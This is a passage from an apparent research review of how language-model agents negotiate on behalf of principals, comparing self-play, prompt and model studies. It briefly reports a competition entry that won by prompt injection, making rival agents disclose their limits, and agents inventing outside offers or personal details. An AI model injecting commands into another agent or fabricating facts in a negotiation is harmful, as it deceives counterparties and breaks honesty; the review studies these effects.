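The gains are probably somewhat overstated. Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing the results, with only 15 negotiations per setting in each condition, so some of the chosen settings will have done well by luck. Their statistical tests do show that the choice of setting affected payoffs. A bigger problem for a firm is that both agents saw the chosen number and had no reason to doubt it. A real counterpart would not see the prompt, and its own principal could adjust its patience too. Liang and Xu leave for future work the case where both principals choose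 strategically.

### Why the two studies disagree

Words alone can change a deal, which counts against the explanation that models respond only to numbers. In Deng and colleagues' early experiment, agents whose prompts described them as busy divided the surplus differently from patient ones, although other instructions also differed.

A study of deadlines gives stronger evidence that wording matters. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud. With the chat version of GPT-5.1, 4% of negotiations ended in a deal when the agents were told the time limit only at the start, compared with 32% when every message came with the number of seconds left. Deals were even more common when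 the countdown was replaced by a repeated line, with no number, that said the deadline was approaching and told the agents to act with urgency.

The agents were able to reach agreement in at least 98% of talks when they had a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit. Under a time limit, they didn't adjust to the time remaining, which they couldn't see. Telling the agents to track the time themselves helped some models but not others. In follow-up runs with this instruction, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 2% to 36%, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 16% to 14%.

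Both sides faced the same deadline in these talks, so it gave neither more leverage. The experiment therefore shows how a deadline affects the chance of a deal, but not who benefits. The combined value of the deals barely changed. The experiment also suggests that a principal's deadline may have little effect if the prompt mentions it once and the model is not reminded of it.

It also suggests that instructions, such as "Act with urgency", may affect an agent differently from descriptions of circumstances. The house buyer's prompt mostly describes his circumstances, which include young children, a cramped apartment and a wife who wants to move. His agent has to work out for itself that these are reasons to concede, and a loyal agent might well hide his hurry instead. This difference can't explain everything, because the weak seller's prompt told her agent fairly plainly that she wanted to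 sell.

A second possible explanation is that Liang and Xu's agents knew each other's patience. Their sellers could see that the buyer was impatient and hold out from the start. In the house sale, only the buyer's agent knew about the buyer's other options, so those options could affect the seller's agent only if the buyer's agent mentioned them or bargained harder because of them. The seller's agent would also have had some reason to doubt any offer the buyer's agent mentioned, since in the original 100 sales per model, o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

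Zhang and colleagues hide the other side's urgency, but their agents negotiate with a script, not a copy of themselves. The script has a private limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, which the agent has to infer from its offers and messages. All 13 models gained 1 to 6 percentage points less of the surplus when the messages contained useful hints about the stance than when they didn't. The models' estimates of the hidden information also didn't improve over ten rounds.

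The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for everything hidden, which closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best strategy against the script. Revealing the script's actual limit, urgency and stance closed the whole gap. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because knowing the facts helps more than knowing their probabilities, and knowing the limit may have helped more than knowing the urgency. Still, the result fits the contrast between the two self-play studies. A capable model can use a fact about the other side that appears in its prompt, but it gets much less from what it has to infer.

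GPT-4o-mini couldn't do even that, and 98% of its gap remained after the script's secrets were revealed. This supports a third explanation, that Shah and colleagues' models were too weak. But Liang and Xu also tested GPT-4o-mini, and patience shifted the split within each of their three capability groups, including the weakest. Qwen3-Max was one of their most capable models, yet it belonged to the family that responded least. Greater capability may help an agent use its principal's position, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will try.

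Whether the numbers are public therefore looks like the most important difference, though no experiment has yet varied only that. *GLEE* (2024), a set of economic games for language models, includes one that could test this. Two players alternate offers to divide a sum of money, and the experimenter can vary whether each knows the other's patience parameter and whether they can talk in ordinary language. Running this game with the same model on both sides would show how much of patience's effect remains when each side's patience is private.

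### Outside options still need a price

Outside options have had the least direct testing. Liang and Xu set them to zero, as did Zhang and colleagues, while Shah and colleagues described them without giving a price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that sellers with a monopoly got higher prices in negotiations between language models, and that the two sides found it harder to converge. Agents can evidently respond when a buyer has no other seller, but comparing market structures doesn't show how far the price falls when one buyer finds a better offer.

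The house sale could answer that with a few changes. Suppose the buyer's prompt drops the target price, says the house is worth $235,000 to him, and adds that he can buy an equally good one for $232,000. The seller's minimum stays at $225,000, and both agents know all of these figures. If they split the difference between the seller's minimum and the buyer's alternative, the price should be $228,500. If the alternative matters only when it is better for the buyer than an even split between $225,000 and $235,000, the price should be $230,000. Cutting the alternative to $228,000 should lower the price to $226,500 in the first case and $228,000 in the second. If the agents still agreed on $230,000, they would be ignoring the buyer's alternative, and he would pay $2,000 more than the other house costs.

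## Do deals with several issues follow each side's priorities?

As in the earlier example of the job candidate and the recruiter, a change in one side's priorities should change which terms each side wins, even if both walk-away points stay the same. It can also increase the total gain. Recent models often find trades that suit both sides' priorities, but the best evidence for this comes from an exercise with one fixed set of priorities. In a study that drew new priorities for every negotiation, the deals followed the first price offered much more closely than they followed the priorities.

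### Two chairs and two lamps

Suppose Ana and Ben are moving out of a shared flat and their agents have to divide two chairs and two lamps. If the agents can't agree, the landlord throws everything away. Each person gets 4 points for each item of the kind they prefer and 1 point for each item of the other kind, so all four items together are worth 10 points to each person.

At first, Ana and Ben both prefer chairs. Any division gives them 10 points in total, so one can gain only what the other loses. If each takes a chair and a lamp, each gets 5 points. If Ben's priorities then reverse so that he prefers lamps, Ana can take both chairs and Ben both lamps, for 8 points each. The total rises from 10 to 16, although neither person's walk-away point has changed, since each would still accept anything better than nothing.

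The next table shows all four combinations of priorities and how four pairs of agents would handle them. Ana's points come first.

| Ana prefers | Ben prefers | Follow both people's priorities | Always one of each | Ana always gets the chairs | Ana always gets her favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Chairs | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| Chairs | Lamps | 8, 8 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Lamps | Chairs | 8, 8 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, 8 |
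| Lamps | Lamps | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 8 | 8, 2 |

The pair that always hands out one of each does fine when Ana and Ben want the same things, but misses 6 of the 16 points when they want different things. The pair that always gives Ana the chairs gets every available point in the second row. Testing only that row would make the pair look like excellent negotiators, but it gets just 4 of 16 points in the third row.

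The last pair is the hardest to detect because its joint gain matches that of the first pair in every row, even though Ben's priorities never affect what he receives. An experimenter therefore has to record what each side got as well as the joint gain.

### An average that is always one half

Early self-play studies mostly reported average payoffs. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had copies of six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, negotiate deals such as a rental agreement. Each copy had a private table showing how much each issue mattered to it and what each option was worth. It also wrote a private note before every message. Both sides got nothing unless they settled every issue within ten rounds. The researchers averaged each model's results over both roles and both starting positions.

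When the copies had opposite interests on a single issue, all six models averaged exactly 0.50 in the deals they completed, because the two copies' shares always add up to 1. The average would be the same whether the copies always gave the landlord everything or responded perfectly to both principals. Davidson and colleagues therefore look only at how often the copies agreed in these games.

With two issues, the average can change. The researchers compared games in which both sides gave the issues the same weights with games in which the weights differed, much like the first two rows of the table. In the flat example, the average would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 of the maximum. In the games where interests were opposed on both issues, the averages for five of the six models rose only from 0.50 to between 0.52 and 0.56, and the sixth fell to 0.45. The possible gain depends on the weights, so the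 comparison with the flat example is rough. GPT-4 completed only 5% of the games with different weights, so its figure is based on very few deals.

An average near one half doesn't identify the mistake either. Ana and Ben average 5 points if each gets one of each item, and also if Ana gets everything.

The most telling games were those in which both sides wanted the same thing. Davidson and colleagues give the example of two friends who share a pizza and both like a lot of cheese. They don't need to trade, only to say what they want. On a single issue of this kind, GPT-4's completed deals reached 0.99 of the possible payoff, but Claude 2's reached only 0.61. The copies of Claude 2 apparently compromised even though they wanted the same thing.

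### What random values can show

Deal or No Deal, a game that Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives a better baseline because the item values change from game to game. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but each has different private values for the items. After chatting, each player privately submits a list of the items they claim, and both get nothing unless the lists are compatible.

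If the values didn't affect who got what, the players would average 5 points per completed deal over many games, whether they split the items evenly or one of them took nearly everything. An average clearly above 5 means that at least one player's priorities affected the division. In an exercise with fixed values, however, a habit that happened to suit those values could produce the same high score.

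*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 against itself in this game. It averaged 0.4 points, because the copies agreed in only 6.8% of games. GPT-4 averaged 4.3. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, trained it on the dialogues with above-average scores, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. Its average rose to 5.8 and its agreement rate to 96.4%.

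Dividing one by the other gives about 6.0 points per completed deal. A division unrelated to the items' values would average 5 points, and the highest possible average is 7.5. So the trained copies' deals did depend on the items' values. They may have depended on only one player's values, since the pair that always gives Ana her favourites also averages more than 5.

The same division for the untrained model gives roughly 5.9 points per deal, although rounding makes that figure imprecise. Training therefore seems to have taught the copies mainly to close deals. It also improved the deals somewhat. The share that were efficient, meaning neither player could have gained without the other losing, rose from about 32% to about 48%.

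In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues also had models divide items that each side valued differently. They treated each model as a strategy and looked for equilibria in the choice of model. This can help a principal choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the deal would change if she valued the items differently.

### What newer models find

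By 2025, the best models were finding nearly all of the available joint gain in a realistic exercise. Zhu and colleagues had each of 13 models negotiate with itself 20 times in the job-offer exercise where pairs of business students reached 87% of the maximum joint gain. They also ran each model with an add-on that, before every message, first recorded the offers so far and inferred the other side's priorities, then planned the next move. The table gives the average joint gain in completed deals for seven of the models.

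| Model | Without the add-on | With the add-on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 95% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

Without the add-on, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, and six of the 13 models did significantly worse. With the add-on, no model did significantly worse than the students.

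However, the recruiter and the candidate had the same private priorities in every run, so a pair that always produced the same job offer could score well if the offer happened to suit them. That luck probably doesn't explain GPT-5's 96%, because the weaker models could also have fallen back on a conventional job offer, and they did much worse. But the exercise can't show whether GPT-5's contracts would have changed if the candidate had wanted something else.

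Claude Opus 4.5's 19 completed deals averaged 80.0% of the maximum, with a margin of error of only 1.2 points, so it may have reached much the same package each time. That would be a fault only if the package stayed the same when the candidate's priorities changed.

Zhu and colleagues report the total gain from these self-play runs but not how the two sides divided it. Their matches between different models suggest that the division varies a lot. In a similar job exercise, their fitted statistical model implies that one side's share had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, after allowing for the models' skill, their roles and who spoke first. The standard deviation for haggling over a single price was about 14 points. If self-play varies as much as the job exercise did, 20 runs would leave a margin of error of about 12 points on the average share, so detecting a modest change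 in the division would take far more runs.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with the same model on both sides. Their games included Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. In one condition, an agent's prompt contained its user's preferences. In the other, the agent had to ask a user about them, with GPT-5.6 Terra playing the user. Having a user to consult raised that side's payoff by 36% in a simple price negotiation, but the change was −0.7% in Deal or No Deal and +1.0% in CaSiNo, each with a margin of error of about 3 points.

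The agents may have learned their users' priorities as well by asking as by reading them in a prompt, or the priorities may have had little effect on the deals either way. Pan and colleagues deliberately kept the priorities the same in both conditions, so we can't tell from their comparison which explanation is right.

### New priorities for every deal

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether deals follow priorities. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers drew new weights for both sides in each negotiation. Buyers always preferred a lower price and sellers a higher one, but the weight they put on price varied. Each side's walk-away point was the worst contract within its permitted ranges, so the walk-away points ruled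 out very little and the weights should have decided most of the terms.

The final agreements followed the first price either side proposed much more closely than they followed the weights. This comparison may understate the influence of the weights, because an agent with a high weight on price might also open with a more extreme price. Even so, it is the most direct evidence on the question and suggests that a principal whose priorities changed would often get much the same deal.

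The researchers also varied what the agents knew, running 100 negotiations in each condition. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Each side's result ran from 0 for its worst contract to 1 for its ideal one. The two sides' results added up to an average of 1.096 when neither side had a list and 1.148 when both did.

This small gain went to the side without the information. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither knew. Sellers apparently used this knowledge to please the buyer instead of asking for something in return. The informed agents in the grocery negotiations also did worse, although they knew the other side's price limit rather than its priorities.

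None of these studies changes one side's weights while keeping the other's fixed. Zhu and colleagues never change the weights, while Liao and colleagues and Cosentino and colleagues redraw both sides' weights at once. Because the redrawn weights are random, one can still estimate each side's influence separately. For each term of the car sale, one could relate the final value to the buyer's and seller's weights on that term. This would give a responsiveness slope for priorities.

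### Three ways to miss a trade

If Ana wants chairs and Ben wants lamps, their agents could still agree that each of them gets a chair and a lamp. Perhaps neither agent found out what the other side wants, or both knew and split everything evenly anyway. Ben's agent may also have lost track of his priorities and asked for chairs.

Telling each agent the other side's priorities tests for the first failure. In the car sale, this helped only a little, even though the agents' private reasoning shows that they understood the information. So not knowing the other side's priorities was not the main problem for Qwen3-235B.

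Some other models may have trouble keeping track of the other side's priorities. Zhu and colleagues tested the first step of their add-on, which records offers and infers those priorities, on 12 models. It significantly improved three of them when used alone, while adding the second step, planning, raised that to six. Grok 4.1 Fast did about as well with the first step alone as with both, which suggests that it had been losing track of what the other side wanted. Claude Opus 4.5 barely improved until the planning step was added, so it seems to have had trouble using the information. The test doesn't separate the two problems perfectly, because the first step can infer the wrong priorities and the second includes an explicit instruction to trade what the agent values little for what it values more.

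Planning did not make the final deals in the car sale more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues made their agents name a concession and a demand before every offer, and individual offers then looked more strategic. The agents in the job exercise used a running record of complete packages to plan each round, which may explain the different result, though the models and tasks also differed.

Detecting even splitting requires looking at the final terms, because a joint gain of 80% could come from meeting halfway on every issue or from giving the wrong side its way on one of them. Cosentino and colleagues checked, offer by offer, whether an agent that moved towards the other side's wishes also gained on its own priorities, and often it didn't. An agent that concedes and gets nothing back is too accommodating, which is a different fault from insisting on even splits.

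The easiest failure to check is an agent misstating its own priorities, because its prompt states them. Untrained GPT-3.5 sometimes invented items or changed its own values during a game of Deal or No Deal. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a training study that uses the same game, describes base models drifting from their assigned values in long dialogues. To prevent this, it adds a one-line reminder of those values before each message.

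Newer models differ widely in how well they work out what a deal is worth to their own principal. Zhu and colleagues found that in matches between different models, GPT-5.2 always calculated its own payoff correctly, while Grok 3 did so 15% of the time and GPT-4.1 5%. But poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain most of the missed gains. The reasoning model o4-mini was right 96% of the time in those matches but found only 78% of the joint gain in self-play. Grok 3 with the add-on still miscalculated in about 85% of its matches, yet found 96% of the joint gain in self-play. To make a good trade, an agent needs to know which issues matter most to each side, and it can often do that without adding up the points.

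An agent may also misstate its principal's priorities on purpose. Ben's agent could pretend that he wants the chairs so that it can ask for something in return for giving them up. A reader can't tell this from forgetting by the messages alone, but can by comparing the agent's private notes with its prompt. In a related check, Davidson and colleagues tested whether agents' offers matched what the agents had called acceptable in their own notes. GPT-4's offers did 91% of the time and Claude 2's 79%. An agent that had forgotten its principal's priorities could still pass that check, because its notes and offers would contain the same mistake.

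## Do the instructions real people write change the deal?

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the agents' instructions, usually by changing a few numbers or phrases in a template. Real people use their own words, and may name a price, ask for a friendly tone, set out a bargaining plan, or forget to mention something important.

In *Agentic Interactions*, the result of a used-car sale depended mainly on who had written the prompts. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic found no measurable benefit for people who told their agents to bargain hard. These results can both be right, because the first study compared whole prompts and the second compared a single feature of them. Neither study changed one person's walk-away price while keeping everything else the same.

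### One car, many playbooks

In *Agentic Interactions*, the economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra asked participants to write a "strategic playbook" for an agent negotiating over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. Each participant wrote one prompt for buying and one for selling. The agents then bargained over several rounds with other participants' agents. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide if they reached a deal and gained nothing if they didn't.

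Participants earned a bonus equal to the average surplus their two agents won, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents always split the surplus evenly would earn $2, and someone whose agents won all of it in both roles would earn $4. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their prompts. The bonus gave everyone the same goal, so personal tastes should not have affected the deals. If every prompt had conveyed that goal equally well, the results would have differed only because of randomness in the model's output.

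Differences between writers accounted for most of the variation, the 73% mentioned earlier. Ellmo (2026), a company blog that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the agents' results were 16.5% more dispersed than those of people who negotiated for themselves. People split the surplus evenly about 35% of the time, while the agents did so only 14% of the time. Long, purposeful prompts can therefore move a model away from the even split that many of the earlier self-play studies found.

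The principals all had the same circumstances, so this doesn't show that the deals followed them. Two people who could both buy from the dealer for $22,000 paid different prices because they had written different prompts. A firm with two purchasing managers might likewise pay two prices for the same part, with nothing in the firm's position to explain the difference.

The car's book value also ran from $18,000 to $22,000, the same range as between the two outside options. A price of $20,000 was therefore both the even split and the middle of the usual price range for that car. Telling which of the two the deals followed would require changing an outside option while keeping the book value fixed.

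The researchers also examined what about the writers mattered. According to their slides, embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the text of the prompts, explained 63% of the variation, while the writers' measured characteristics explained about 17%. Embeddings contain so many numbers that they can fit some differences by chance, but the gap is large. What people wrote evidently mattered much more than anything a questionnaire could have predicted.

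Still, 17% is a lot for characteristics that the agents never saw. Gender and personality helped predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. *Agentic Interactions* introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goal. Two people who want the same thing from the same car sale may get different prices because one writes better instructions.

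### Hard bargaining in an office market

*Project Deal* was closer to everyday trading, with real belongings and owners who wanted different things. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they wanted, and how their agents should behave. The answers went into a custom prompt for each person's agent. The agents posted adverts, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

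The company ran the market four times with the same people and instructions. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, so the same model negotiated both sides of every sale. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, and its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, determined what each person took home.

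Some participants wanted a gentle agent. One said he was trading with co-workers and didn't want them to think of him as a haggler. But another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Claude read all the interviews afterwards and marked which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, and the researchers compared those participants' results with everyone else's.

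| Outcome | Difference for people who asked for aggressive bargaining | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | 5.2 percentage points higher | 0.43 |
| Sale price, before adjusting for asking prices | About $6 higher | Not given |
| Sale price, after adjusting for asking prices | $0.95 higher | 0.275 |
| Price paid when buying | $0.56 higher | 0.778 |

None of the three differences with a p-value is statistically significant. The $6 gap is half the median price of $12, but the aggressive sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounts for nearly all of the gap.

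The agents did follow instructions about style. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and got one that wiped away tears and tipped its hat as it negotiated. The agent bought the folding bicycle mentioned earlier for $65, although its own advert had said it could spend up to $100. The instruction changed how the agent talked, but we don't know whether it changed the price, because no plain-spoken agent tried to buy the same bicycle with Rowan's budget.

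### A higher asking price or a tougher manner?

Agents may follow the prices their principals state and disregard the manner they ask for. When two copies meet halfway between opening offers of $90 and $50, as in the earlier bicycle example, raising the seller's asking price to $110 raises the final price from $70 to $80. Telling her agent to sound tougher changes the price only if the agent also opens higher or concedes more slowly. The agent can use a stated price directly, but it has to turn "negotiate hard" into numbers of its own, and it may only make its wording firmer.

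In this example, the deal follows the asking price, not the walk-away price. Similarly, the agreements in the ten-term car sale followed the first price proposed.

However, *Project Deal* doesn't establish that a higher asking price earns more for the same item. Dividing $6 by $26 gives 23 cents on the dollar, but this ratio compares different people selling different things, so it doesn't show how much a seller gains by asking for a dollar more. Someone who asks $26 more may just own something better. Anthropic kept each owner's instructions the same in all four runs, so it never observed one item with two stated prices.

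Adjusting for the asking price may remove the part of people's toughness that worked, because those who want their agents to bargain hard may express this partly by naming a high price. The adjusted analysis tests only whether asking for aggression helps at a given asking price. Its result is also hard to interpret because the figure is in dollars, while the accompanying note describes the outcome as the fraction the agent captured of the gap between the asking price and the minimum price.

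The company also didn't choose at random who would ask for aggression. Those participants may have differed in what they bought, how keen they were to sell, or what else they told Claude. Claude made a single yes-or-no judgement about each person, so someone who mentioned driving a hard bargain in passing counted the same as someone who insisted on it, which would tend to obscure any real effect.

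The estimates are also imprecise. Calculated from the published p-values, the 95% range for aggressive buyers runs from paying about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more. For aggressive sellers, the range runs from an 8-point lower chance of a sale to an 18-point higher one. A saving of $3.30 would be large on items with a median price of $12. The results rule out a dramatic benefit from asking for hard bargaining, but they don't rule out a useful one.

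An agent's model can affect the price it asks for, even when the owner has stated one. In the two mixed runs, the same owner's lab-grown ruby went on sale with the same instructions, including any price the owner had named in the interview. The Opus agent asked for $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. The Haiku agent asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

### Prompts written to win

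The employees in *Project Deal* mentioned their preferred style in a short chat, whereas entrants in a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked hard on their instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. GPT-4o-mini ran every agent, so the same model played both sides. The entrants practised on sales of a used lamp and a used table, revised their prompts, and submitted a final version. Each agent then met every other agent in a chair sale, a rental negotiation and a job negotiation, which produced about 120,000 negotiations.

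Entrants wrote prompts on how to bargain. Before each negotiation, the organisers added a standard description of the exercise to the entrant's prompt, giving the facts of the case.

GPT-4.5 rated how much every prompt emphasised warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and dominance, such as assertiveness and competitive tactics, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals significantly more often but won less for themselves in those deals. Agents with more dominant prompts were not significantly more or less likely to reach a deal. In the deals they completed, they won more for themselves, but the joint gain was smaller.

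Style can therefore change a deal between two copies of one model, and the choice of outcome decides whether it seems to help. If a warm agent closed 80% of its negotiations with 45% of the surplus, it would win 36% of the available surplus on average. A colder one that closed 60% with 55% of the surplus would win 33%. Judged only by its completed deals, the colder agent would look better. (These numbers are invented, but in the rental and job negotiations the warmer agents did earn more points overall, because they failed to agree less often.)

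Some features of the design made an effect of instructions easier to find than in the office market. The organisers chose GPT-4o-mini with low randomness because it followed prompts more faithfully in pilot tests. The prompts ranged from cold and domineering to warm and submissive, and each agent negotiated with all the others. As in *Project Deal*, though, nobody assigned the styles at random, so people who wrote warmer prompts may also have written clearer ones.

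GPT-4o-mini also played both sides in Shah and colleagues' house sales, where its median price hardly changed when either side's leverage did. In the competition, it did respond to bargaining styles, which fits the earlier suggestion that instructions on how to negotiate affect an agent more than descriptions of its circumstances do.

The prompt that claimed the most surplus owed its success to prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in ordinary messages so that the other side's model obeys them. Vaccaro and colleagues report that this made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. The prompt's author, who worked for a company that sells negotiating software to large corporations, combined the attack with a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Whenever opponents then offered worse terms than they had revealed they would accept, the agent asked, "How am I supposed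 to do that?"

A seller whose agent falls for this attack is in the same position as one whose agent announces her minimum. The competition also rewarded agents for leaving the other side satisfied, and the attack ranked in the bottom 4% on that measure.

The best all-round prompt made the agent prepare before negotiating. The agent had to analyse its role and objectives, work out what each item was worth, set an acceptable range and a walk-away threshold, consider the other side's priorities, and choose among several strategies. The prompt also included safeguards against revealing this analysis to the other side. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain, the 93rd for its own gain and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction.

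A prompt like this could plausibly make deals follow a principal's limits more closely, because the agent works out what a number implies before it starts to bargain. But every agent in a given role received the same facts, so the competition shows which prompts did well in one position and doesn't test whether an agent would have adjusted if the position had changed.

### Does the model matter more than the instructions?

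In *Project Deal*, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus rather than Haiku represented the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. Both effects were statistically significant. Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than prompting, and notes some tension with *Agentic Interactions*. In the slides for that study, better models made "not much of a difference".

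One reason may be that the advantage comes from having a better model than the other side. Replacing Haiku with Opus for both buyer and seller should raise the price by $2.68 and lower it by $2.45, for a net change of only 23 cents. If the car experiment upgraded both sides' agents together, it would have found little change in the average price for the same reason. (This cancellation isn't guaranteed for every pair of models, since Liang and Xu found that the self-play split differed by company.)

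For two principals who use the same model, then, the main advantage that *Project Deal* measured disappears.

Anthropic could also measure the effect of models more precisely than the effect of instructions. It assigned the models at random and could compare the price of the same item under each, but for instructions it had to compare different people. As a result, it could detect a $2.45 effect of the buyer's model but would probably have missed an equally large effect of the buyer's instructions. The 95% range for aggressive buyers includes a saving of that size, so the data don't show that the buyer's model mattered more than a request to bargain hard.

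*Project Swap*, published in September 2026, made a more controlled comparison. Employees at six Anthropic offices each offered a book and sent a Claude agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

The reruns used the same people and books, so the differences between owners that complicate *Project Deal* can't explain this result. It does depend on how widely the researchers varied the models and the instructions. The result also comes from a market where agents had to find partners as well as bargain. In *Project Deal*, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, which may be due as much to spotting opportunities as to haggling.

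The next table sets the comparisons side by side.

| Setting | What differed | What stayed the same | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car sale | Whole playbooks, tested before use | The car, both outside options and the goal | Results varied mainly with the writer |
| Office market, by instruction | Whether the owner asked for aggression | The market rules, but not the people or items | No significant effect |
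| Office market, by model | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 | The item, its owner and the owner's instructions | Opus got better prices in both roles |
| Book exchange, reruns | Models and instructions | The people and their books | The model mattered more |
| Prompt competition | Whole prompts, revised after practice | The model and the facts of each case | Warm prompts closed more deals, and dominant ones won more per deal |

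Instructions had clear effects in the first and last rows. In both, people wrote complete strategies, tested them, and had a reason to make them effective. They could find out what "negotiate hard" did to the price and rewrite it if it did nothing. The employees in *Project Deal* had one short interview and no chance to test anything. Many also had little reason to care about a few dollars when they were trading with colleagues and spending money the company had given them.

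The measures also differ. The car experiment involved a single $4,000 surplus, while *Project Deal* averaged dollar differences over goods ranging from ping-pong balls to a snowboard. If aggressive bargaining gained an extra tenth of the surplus in every deal, it would be worth $400 on the car but perhaps 50 cents on a small item, which is easy to miss amid ordinary price variation.

No row in the table isolates the effect of a stated price, but a small change to the office market's reruns could. For each item, the researchers could randomly raise the owner's minimum by a fifth, raise the asking price by a fifth, add a sentence asking for hard bargaining, or change nothing. Comparing the same item under each version would show whether deals respond to the minimum, the asking price or the request for hard bargaining. If the researchers did this for half of the sellers in two runs, the margin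 of error would probably be similar to the one on the seller's model effect, about $2.40, so detecting a smaller effect would take more runs.

### Preferences that never reached the agent

One participant in *Project Deal* ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. If he had mentioned his snowboard in the interview, his agent failed him. Otherwise, the agent did well to work out his taste but didn't know he already had the same board. The deal looks the same either way, so we can't tell whether an agent ignored an instruction without knowing whether it received that instruction.

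*Project Swap* measured this. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent ranked the same ten after a five-minute chat with the participant. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would have given 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, but an agent that gets this many pairs wrong could easily negotiate well for the wrong book.

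According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants, and much less because of how they traded. Suppose a reader would most enjoy a thriller, but her agent thinks she would prefer a memoir. If the agent trades her book for the memoir, it has bargained successfully but was wrong about what she wanted. If it knows she wants the thriller and takes the memoir when it could have had the thriller, it has traded badly. Comparing the result with both her ranking of the books and the agent's shows which mistake it made.

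A mismatch between the rankings still has more than one possible cause. The reader may never have mentioned thrillers, or she may have said that she loves them and the agent drew the wrong conclusion. Reading the chat could show which happened. People are also not perfectly consistent, so even an agent that understood everything might not reach 100% agreement. Having participants rank the same books again a week later would show how much agreement to expect.

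In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed people before the negotiating agent's prompt was written, so information could also be lost between the interview and the prompt. A seller might say that a friend has offered her $60 for her bicycle. If that figure is in the interview but not in the prompt, whoever wrote the prompt left it out. If it is in the prompt and the agent sells for $50, the agent broke its limit. If she said only that $70 would be nice, she set no limit, so a sale at $50 may disappoint her but breaks no instruction.

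The car experiment largely avoided this problem by assigning everyone the same goal and outside options. Participants couldn't have withheld their real preferences, because the experiment paid them only for surplus, but they could still write a plan that served the goal badly. A more obedient model would not help, because an agent that faithfully follows a poor plan gets a poor result. There is also a related danger that no prompt can cover every situation, so the model's own aims, which the writer can't see, fill the gaps. The slides call this "specification hazard".

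*Project Deal* includes a small example of gap-filling. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. Another employee's agent, which had been slow to answer, said it had been busy moving into a new home and mentioned an odd story about a chair. It had invented both details. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, and the two employees and the dog did meet. But an agent whose principal hasn't told it her minimum price or how long she can wait also has to fill those gaps to judge whether a deal is good.

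## What pulls deals back to the model's defaults, and can that be reduced?

Asking prices and opening offers are the best-supported causes, because researchers have changed each one and seen the agreed price move. Models also tend to divide things equally, agree readily, and get different results as buyers than as sellers, but the explanations for these patterns are mostly inferred. Several remedies raise an agent's average gain, but no study has yet shown that any of them makes prices follow each principal's limit more closely.

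### Asking prices and opening offers

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* tests both causes in its benchmark, AgoraBench, using three versions of a camera sale. The seller's initial price is $550 in the first version and $520 in the second, and the buyer makes the first offer in the third. The table gives the average agreed price for three older Gemini models.

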